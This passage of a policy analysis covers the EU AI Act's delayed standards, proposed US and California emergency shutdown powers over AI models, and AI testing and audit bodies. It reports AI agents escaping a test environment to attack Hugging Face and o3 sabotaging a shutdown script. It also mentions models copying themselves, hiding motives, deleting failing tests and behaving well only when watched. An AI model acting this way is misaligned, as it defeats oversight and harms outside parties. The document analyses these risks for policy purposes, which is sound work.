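The EU applied some parts of the Act without waiting for harmonised standards. Since 2 August 2026, companies that release new systems for generating text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. The Commission had proposed a six-month extension for these older systems and CCIA Europe wanted twelve months, but legislators allowed only four.

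Companies can mark content by attaching a record of its origin to the file or by hiding a pattern in the content itself. Neither method is dependable, because a screenshot removes the attached record and rewriting a passage can destroy a pattern in its wording. The Act allows for this by requiring marks to be effective and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible".

This wording let the duty start before the technique was fully ready. Companies have to use the methods that exist and improve them as the technology develops. The public gets less certain protection, because a company could comply fully while many of its images circulate without a mark. Officials also have to decide how much is feasible. A missing mark would usually do less harm than an error by a medical device, which makes an imperfect technique easier to accept.

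The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also created a ban. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if it foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists examples of safeguards, including filtering requests and training models to refuse. Under the preamble, whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on the state of the art.

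Companies had just over four months to prepare for this ban and no harmonised standard to follow. Legislators were therefore willing to impose a duty without a standard when the harm was obvious and companies already had workable safeguards. The lack of standards was a stronger reason to postpone the high-risk rules because those rules cover many kinds of product and require much more than preventing one type of output.

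### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, including the most capable ones, took effect on 2 August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested any standards for these rules, and it relies on a code of practice instead.

Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from AI developers, researchers and civil society groups. They began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months after the date set in the Act but three weeks before the rules started to apply. The work took around nine months, compared with 38 for the first high-risk standard. It was faster partly because the drafters did not need national standards organisations to agree and vote.

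The code is also less specific than a good technical standard. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, consists mostly of process duties, such as writing a safety framework, defining unacceptable levels of risk, testing models and reporting serious incidents, and leaves many of the details to developers.

Companies can use the code to show how they comply, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity, so the Commission remains freer to disagree than it would be under a harmonised standard. Companies may also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show their compliance another way. The original Act let the Commission make the code generally valid across the EU through a further legal act, but the 2026 regulation removed that power.

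The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply. Developers therefore risked less if they made mistakes during that year. Legislators could have used a similar arrangement for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Technical help available when they were first due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | No harmonised standard with legal effect | Legislators postponed the rules by 12 or 16 months |
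| Marking AI-generated content | Working but unreliable techniques | The duty started on time for new systems and four months later for older ones |
| General-purpose models | A voluntary code, finished three weeks earlier | The rules started on time, with fines possible a year later |

The rules that started on time depended less on detailed standards. Developers of general-purpose models could follow a broad code, and companies marking content only had to do what was feasible. The high-risk rules also use broad words like "appropriate", but legislators had designed them around detailed standards and were unwilling to apply the rules without them.

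### Did the deadline fail?

The deadline did not achieve its stated purpose. People applying for jobs or loans did not get the promised protection in August 2026, and companies did not get the standards they were supposed to follow. The next date is also less credible, because legislators changed the timetable in the final week and companies now have some reason to expect another extension.

But the deadline does seem to have moved work forward. The committee was writing standards that the Commission had requested. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reports that in September 2025 the boards overseeing CEN and CENELEC's technical work stopped registering unrelated AI proposals until the public comment stage for the requested standards was complete. The boards acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met real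 market needs.

In October 2025 the boards went further and adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. The law firm CMS reports that the package removed some of the stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Both decisions came before the Commission proposed delaying the August 2026 date. The national organisations approved the first standard in June 2026, slightly earlier than the committee had predicted in September 2025.

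This is good evidence that the deadline changed priorities, but weaker evidence that the work would not have begun without it. The joint committee already existed when the Commission made its request, and the international standard for managing AI appeared without an EU deadline. European experts would probably have written standards anyway, but they would have had less reason to fit them to the Act or finish them by 2026.

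According to CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcuts taken to save time could undermine agreement and have serious unintended consequences. If a standard is badly drafted, companies could gain the presumption of conformity without making their systems much safer. Nobody can tell yet whether this will happen, because most of the standards are unfinished.

The main mistake was probably to underestimate the lead time. If legislators had allowed 41 months from May 2023 to produce and cite a standard, and another 12 months for companies to adapt, the rules would have started in October 2027, two months before the date now set for sensitive uses. This calculation relies on hindsight and covers only the first standard. The experts might also have worked more slowly with a 2027 deadline. An early date can therefore be useful even if it slips, provided that something starts on that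 date.

EU legislators postponed the classification of high-risk systems, the technical requirements and most of the duties on companies together, and set no interim requirements for those systems. American carmakers, by contrast, faced interim limits during their extra year. The legislators could have started with the duties that depend least on standards, such as keeping technical documents and logs, and postponed the rest.

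Little time is left to adopt the remaining standards. The first one took three months from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. If the others take as long, and companies need the six months the Commission proposed, the national organisations would have to adopt the standards for sensitive uses by about March 2027. The telecommunications groups wanted a full year, which would mean citing the standards this month.

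Some product makers face a longer wait for standards. The regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with existing product safety law. The committees are supposed to base these on the AI standards, most of which don't exist yet, so much of the work will have to wait until those are finished. Even if the Commission had made the request on the day the regulation took effect, and the first new standard also took 41 months, it would arrive in December 2029, 16 months after the rules for those products begin to apply.

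## Emergency shutdown powers over AI systems

EU legislators postponed their rules for high-risk AI systems partly because companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. An emergency shutdown power has a different timing problem. A government may never use it, but in an emergency it would need the power within hours, too little time to pass a law. Supporters therefore want the power in place now, even though nobody can guarantee that an order would stop every copy of a model. Critics worry that officials could abuse the power, or that people would rely on it and find it didn't work.

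### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The first accounts, including Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, said the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

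The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then nobody knew which company to send a shutdown order to, so an order would have come a week after the attack ended.

Three days after OpenAI's discovery, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives.

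### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the shutdown power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks.

The bill covers companies that operate an AI system, offer it to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Because those prices tend to fall, a system could drop out of coverage without changing. If they fell by 30% a year, computing power that costs $150 million today would cost about $74 million in two years. CISA could correct this, since it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

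Covered companies would need to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that one of four incidents had happened:

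- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it behaved in a way nobody intended and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Before issuing the order, the secretary would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a company might only have to suspend some accounts. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company.

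A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't specify when an order expires or what a company must do to resume service.

Companies could face civil penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the larger penalty would quickly ruin it. A company earning $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a while. The secretary could therefore also refer a case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

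### A power on the first day and instructions on the last

The secretary could issue an order as soon as the bill became law. CISA would have 90 days to write the rule requiring companies to be able to carry out such an order, and 180 days to publish voluntary standards explaining how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore receive an order before they were required to prepare for one, and would have to comply with the rule before CISA explained how.

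This sequence is more reasonable than it looks, because companies can already stop serving a model from their own computers, as Anthropic did in June when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An early order could work in a simple case like that. The standards would be more useful in complicated cases, such as an agent whose tools and servers belong to several firms.

The 90-day deadline is unrealistic if CISA follows its usual procedure of publishing a draft rule and considering public comments. In March 2022 Congress gave CISA about three and a half years to write rules on reporting cyberattacks, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. The agency could try to issue a temporary shutdown rule without waiting for comments, which American law permits when there is good cause. But it would then have to decide quickly what counts as a working shutdown mechanism, with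 little agreed practice among companies to copy.

### Whether the bill would have covered the breach

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a way to stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply to the incident that prompted it.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had left their controlled environment, so the breach probably didn't count as red-teaming. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have said that the whole episode was part of a structured test.

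As with the testing exception in the AI Incident Reporting Act, the better reading is that the exclusion ends once the system attacks an outsider. On that reading, the breach would probably count as a loss-of-control scenario, even without deaths or $100 million of damage, because OpenAI had not intended its agents to break into a real company. But officials shouldn't have to argue over what "testing" means during an attack. Congress could prevent this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system gains unauthorised access to anything outside the test.

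The bill doesn't explicitly exclude unreleased models, but its definition of a covered company may do so in effect. The company must offer "such technology" to others and have earned $500 million from it in the previous year. If "such technology" means a particular model, the bill can't cover an unreleased one. It also wouldn't cover a model released in March 2027 until January 2028, because the model would have earned nothing in 2026. Developers replace their best models every few months, so on this reading the bill would seldom cover the newest ones.

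If "such technology" means all of a company's expensive AI systems together, OpenAI's revenue from its other products would bring the unreleased model under the bill. A court might prefer this interpretation, since the narrower reading defeats much of the bill's purpose.

CISA could fix only one of these problems. The bill lets it revise who and what is covered, so it could add unreleased models. Only Congress could change the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing.

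The reporting rule is also too slow for an emergency. Companies would have 15 days to tell the government about an incident, and the Hugging Face attack was over in three days. CISA could investigate on its own initiative and demand documents, but it would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

### Other proposals in Congress

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. The company, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. That removes the danger of officials misusing the switch, but it doesn't help if the company chooses to keep its model running.

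On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that such an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for programs that check prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his own bill imperfect but necessary.

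The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations control AI agents on their own networks. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidance on finding every agent in a system, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to include these safeguards when they buy or deploy agents. The guidelines would be voluntary for everyone else, as Common Dreams points out.

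This bill contains no power to shut down a model, but it might help the victim of an attack more than a shutdown order would. An escaped agent wouldn't identify itself, but a network that refused access to every unidentified agent could still keep it out, unless it stole somebody's credentials or found another way in. The victim also wouldn't have to wait for the developer to discover whose agent it was.

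The FRONTIER Act, the federal disclosure bill, also contains a shutdown power. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover models still in development. Officials could act before any harm occurred, but they would need convincing evidence of a catastrophe that hadn't happened yet.

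### California's recommendations

In September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047 and its shutdown requirement, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider such a requirement (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, CalMatters, 2026). In response, the state's Government Operations Agency wrote "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's proposals, which are broader than anything in the federal bills.

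Developers would have to work with cloud providers to prepare plans for containing a dangerous model, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The plans would include stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly, partly to check that the model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Because the plans cover training as well as products on sale, they would apply to an unreleased model like the one in the July breach.

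UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan in which the developer would be the first responsible for containing its model, and the state would step in only if the developer refused or failed to act. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate the incident and update its guidance.

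An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Requiring court review first would protect companies better but could give an escaped model several more hours to spread. Review afterwards is better in a real emergency, if judges can act within a day or two. If the case took months, a company could lose most of the value of its model even if it won.

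The report would also shorten the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The existing 24-hour limit for the most urgent dangers would remain. These deadlines fit an emergency power much better than the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act.

Its most ambitious proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI research, and the state could cap it. Unlike a shutdown order, a cap could slow dangerous work before an incident occurred. It would also avoid the difficult question of how much human involvement is enough.

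A cap on computing power would still be hard to set. Suppose a developer may use 10,000 of its 100,000 AI chips for automated research. If better software lets each chip do twice as much work, the developer gets twice the research under the same cap, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. They would also have to decide what counts as research, since the same agent may fix bugs in a chatbot, which is ordinary product work, and in the program that trains the next model. Requiring disclosure for several months before imposing a cap would help regulators learn where to draw the line.

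None of this is law yet. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in his commentary *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that such rules must be in place within about nine months, because AI might begin to improve itself fully by next summer. That forecast is at the early end, but the date the rules take effect matters even under a later one. An ordinary Californian law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. But the legislature can make an urgent law effective immediately with a two-thirds majority, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses.

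| Proposal | Who could stop a system | When | Would it reach a model still in testing? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After one of four kinds of incident | Doubtful | Introduced 23 July; not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | When the company chooses | Probably not, since it applies to models on sale | Fast-track vote blocked 16 September; not passed |
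| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations, on their own networks | When an agent breaks their rules | Only if it enters such a network | Announced 9 September; not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Not passed; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company doesn't act | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Yes | Not yet law |

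The four federal bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors could introduce them again in the new Congress.

### What a shutdown can and can't reach

A shutdown is easiest when the developer runs the only copies of a model on its own servers, because it can cut off customers' access immediately. If cloud companies or large customers also run copies, each of them has to shut theirs down. The developer then needs a complete list of those copies and a contact at every firm who can be reached at night.

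A shutdown order cannot reliably stop a copy of a model on servers whose owner is outside the government's reach. Someone might have stolen the model or downloaded weights that the developer published, or, in a more extreme case, the model might have copied itself. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges this difficulty. Officials could ask other governments and cloud companies for help, but they would have to find the copy first.

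A developer's network partly determines how much time there is to stop a copy of a model from escaping. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and would take around 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from that part of its network to 100 megabits a second, copying would take about 22 hours. A limit like this is ordinary network engineering, and it could give the developer enough time to shut the model down before the copy is complete. A copy also needs expensive chips to run on, so cloud companies that check their customers have some chance of noticing it.

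The model itself could interfere with a shutdown. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their shutdown mechanisms. Much of the evidence comes from artificial tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems at the time, and one plausible explanation is that training had rewarded it for finishing tasks despite obstacles.

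These tests show why developers shouldn't put the switch where the model can change it, though they don't show that a current model could defeat a well-protected one. Agents increasingly help to write and run the developer's own software, so keeping them away from the shutdown controls takes deliberate effort. DW notes the concern that more sophisticated models may learn to bypass a kill switch anyway.

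A drill could test much of this. The developer could start a large number of agents on realistic work, have an outsider order a shutdown without warning, and measure how long the last agent takes to stop. The outsider would then search the logs for activity that continued. Drills would reveal ordinary failures, such as an expired password, a cloud account missing from the list, or an emergency contact who left the company months ago. They would reveal less about a model that detected the drill and cooperated only because it was being observed.

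### Losing a service overnight

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the problem of what happens to businesses that depend on a halted model. Many customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to another model. Switching is harder for a company that has spent months testing one model for a delicate task, such as handling insurance claims, because a replacement may behave differently.

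Many businesses rely on the same few models, so a shutdown can hurt thousands of them at once. If 5,000 firms each lost $20,000, a one-day shutdown would cost $100 million, the same amount of damage that can trigger an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. A shutdown during a cyberattack could also help the attackers if the victims were using the same model to defend themselves.

The bill deals poorly with the damage a shutdown could cause. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rule on shutdown capability. But the secretary's shutdown orders would have to be proportionate only to the incident, and the secretary would have no explicit duty to weigh the damage from the shutdown itself. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure is better, although it also applies only to the choice among measures that would remove the danger.

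Earlier versions of a model can reduce the damage from a shutdown. If a flaw appeared in the newest version, customers could return to the previous one while the developer investigated. This works only if the old version is still running and doesn't share the flaw. Hospitals and power companies should also know how to do their essential work without the model for a few days.

### Misuse, vague triggers and false reassurance

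The sceptics include Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They object that officials could misuse a shutdown power, that its triggers are vague, and that it could make people feel safer than they are.

Misuse is a realistic worry because a shutdown order could severely damage one company and benefit its competitors. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a single cabinet member would decide whether an incident had happened, after consulting two other officials appointed by the same president. The company's confidential submissions would be exempt from public records requests, which would protect security secrets but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government had a good reason for the order.

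American legislators have faced a similar objection. A 2010 Senate bill would have given the president emergency powers over privately owned networks that supported critical infrastructure, and critics called it an "internet kill switch". After the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests in January 2011, the bill's sponsors introduced a new version stating that nobody could use it to shut down the internet. Neither version became law. Stopping one AI model is much less drastic than cutting off a country's communications, but people also use AI models to find information and write, so a government could abuse a shutdown order in a similar way.

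The vagueness is most obvious in the bill's definition of loss of control. A system meets it by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if the harm is trivial. If a customer tells a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes the tests that the program keeps failing, officials could claim that a covered incident had happened. Their order would still have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down the whole model. But a company might have to obey a disproportionate order for weeks before a judge ruled against it.

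Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* says the power is for cases when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm". The bill's text extends the power well beyond such cases for models on the market, but may not extend it far enough for models in testing. Legislators could fix both problems by allowing the shutdown of any model, released or not, only when there is serious harm or strong evidence that it is imminent.

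Thierer's complaint about a "false baseline" of safety is harder to answer by redrafting. Officials might think that a kill switch had solved the problem, and companies might take more risks because they expected to be able to stop a model that misbehaved. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of serious incidents that a shutdown would stop in time, and let *r* be the increase in incidents because people have become less careful. The power reduces the number of incidents that do serious damage only if:

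(1 + *r*) × (1 − *s*) < 1

If shutdowns stop half of all incidents, the number of incidents would have to double before the power did more harm than good. If they stop only 10%, an increase of just over 11% would be enough. The objection is therefore much stronger against a switch that rarely works than against one that works fairly often. Nobody knows the value of *s*, but the July breach suggests that it could be low when companies are slow to notice what their agents are doing.

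Supporters reply that an imperfect way to stop a system is better than none. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act as a commonsense safeguard for keeping humans in control (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). Congressman Ted Lieu published a comparison of shutdown powers to brakes, which allow people to drive fast. The comparison is fair for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights are already public, because the developer can't shut down copies that other people run.

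The supporters have the better argument about whether the power should exist. Waiting until a shutdown always works would mean waiting forever, since nobody can take back a published model. A legal power imposes little burden while officials leave it unused, and the duty to prepare for it would make companies find out where their models are running. But the critics are right that the power needs limits, and the AI Kill Switch Act has too few. It should adopt Perez's proposals that an order lapse after a short period and set the conditions for resuming service. A court should have to approve any extension, and the secretary should have to publish the reasons for the order, with only genuine security secrets removed. These limits would barely delay stopping a dangerous model, because they would all apply after the order took effect.

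## Whether agencies and auditors could carry out the rules

An official can safely lift a shutdown order only if somebody can show that the fault is gone. Whoever does this must understand frontier models, have access to the model and the company's records, and use reliable tests. Governments can employ such people or rely on private auditors.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government set up a £100 million taskforce to study frontier models. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute (AISI). A minister's answer to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks, and autonomous systems among AISI's concerns. AISI tests models and advises the government, but it isn't a regulator and can't order a company to change a model.

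Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defended this arrangement but did not rule out a law requiring tests before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Voluntary access has produced useful evidence. AISI recorded agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking unauthorised actions during cyber tests, although it found no real-world harm.

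The institute also depends on the US government. In ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testing bodies from such models for a time. AISI had resumed its work by 12 October with models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law that stopped a company from selling an untested model in the UK couldn't make the US government allow the test, so British customers might lose access to the model.

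On 12 October Narayan also announced measures against AI threats. Ministers will use frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems, building on internal events that found over 400 software flaws. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre will help work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. The government is considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and other essential services from AI risks, Tech.eu reports.

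Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the package contains "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to the victims.

Her criticism is accurate, but the cybersecurity work is still worth doing. A government monitoring service has already helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Her most serious point is about victims. The bill makes providers of essential services report cyber incidents, as a minister explained in March in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a hospital can report only an intrusion it notices, and it may not realise that an AI agent was responsible. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company,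 told Infosecurity Magazine that the intrusion by an OpenAI agent into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light. Developers have the agents' logs, so they should have to report too.

### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work in the United States. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for 2024, while the Institute for Progress now recommends $84 million a year.

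OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let NIST's AI centre test important models before release. NIST is not a regulator, so the centre can't demand access to a model or require a company to fix one. According to ITPro, the US government can also test AI under existing military rules. The EU has much clearer powers on paper. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses.

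The bills in Congress would not necessarily put the testers in the same department as the officials who need them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would only have to consult the Commerce Department before ordering a shutdown. Consultation may be enough if the two departments have practised together. Otherwise officials could lose hours working out who should examine the model and whether the developer has to cooperate.

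The auditors that Wasil and colleagues wanted to place inside AI companies would have less legal backing than nuclear inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site and check the plant against written licence conditions, and the commission can shut the reactor down. An AI auditor would have no licence conditions to check against and, under current law, no similar agency to call. The auditor could still warn the government early, which was the proposal's main purpose.

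Wasil and colleagues also wanted the government to hire people who can forecast capabilities and work out how an attacker might use them. An engineer who can measure a model's skill at finding software flaws may not know which flaws would let someone turn off a city's water.

### China's emergency system

Chinese regulators have stronger legal access to models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But the assessments mostly concern content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a national standard from 2025 that covers 31 risks, including discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of individual rights. The standard is only a recommendation, and much less of it deals with catastrophic risks.

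China also has an established system for managing emergencies, which gives officials defined responsibilities and ways to mobilise resources quickly. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued non-binding guidelines that apply this system to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

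An early test came in 2026, when technology companies and local governments began to use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. The national cybersecurity response team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. But the regulators were mostly telling state bodies to stop using a product. Containing a dangerous model inside a private laboratory would require different skills and much more technical information.

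Some Chinese institutions are developing those skills. A government-affiliated research institute assessed 15 models that write code and classed two as high risk, partly because it feared amateurs could use such models to produce complete cyberattacks. The paper recommends that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers plan their safeguards in advance. Without such a requirement, officials learn little from the companies. A survey cited in the paper found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

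### The new audit laws

American states are relying more on private auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September 2026.

The first, SB 813, creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as able to assess AI risks. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising these auditors. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency can suspend or remove an auditor for reasons such as a conflict of interest, poor cybersecurity or false statements in its application.

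No developer has to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the law makes an audit relevant evidence, which could help the developer but wouldn't settle the case.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors, which the agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that day, auditors must register before selling or carrying out audits of compliance with California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report misconduct through the register, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the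 California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

In November the state's advisers went much further and recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license verifiers to do this. UA.News reports that the verifiers would turn state standards into test procedures, get enough access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings.

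| Measure | Must developers have audits? | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | Criteria for verifiers due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors must register | From 1 January 2029 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year | From 2028 |
| California's November recommendations | Yes, from training onwards | Not yet law |

The deadlines are poorly aligned, because Illinois will need auditors as soon as California's criteria for verifiers are due, a year before California has to open its register. Newsom has ordered the agency to work faster on both of California's laws. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has also drafted legislation based on the November recommendations and wants it passed within 30 days. If compulsory testing starts soon afterwards, California will have to recognise verifiers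 provisionally or let developers delay testing until it has some.

### What auditors can check without agreed tests

An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to set two levels of audit standards, one for complying with the law and a higher one for good safety practice, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission. Letting verifiers propose their own methods instead avoids a long wait like the one for the EU's standards and allows several approaches to compete. But a developer could choose the verifier with the easiest tests, so the agency needs enough expertise to notice.

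Much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on new science:

| Question | What an auditor can do now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its safety plan? | Compare the plan with test logs, emails and release dates | Whether the plan was good enough |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Check who has access, and hire hackers to attempt a theft | Whether a leading spy agency would succeed |
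| Can the company stop its agents? | Order an unannounced drill | Whether a model would interfere in a real emergency |
| Does the model have a dangerous ability? | Test for it | Whether a model that failed the test was hiding the ability |
| Will the model behave safely in use? | Examine a sample of its behaviour | Whether it behaves differently outside the test, or fails very rarely |

Auditors can often prove that something is wrong with a model, but they can't prove that it is safe. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000. An auditor who gives it 3,000 tasks has about a 74% chance of seeing no sabotage. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will sabotage about 100 of them.

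As a rule of thumb, if a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean results, that limit is one in 1,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a model used a million times a day. This also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers, which nobody can reliably check yet.

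An audit report should make limited claims. Financial auditors say whether a company's accounts give a fair picture under accounting rules, and don't promise that the company will survive. An AI auditor could confirm that a developer followed its plan, protected its model's weights and ran certain tests, without calling the model safe. SB 813 takes a small step in this direction by requiring the agency to announce that its criteria do not endorse any AI system.

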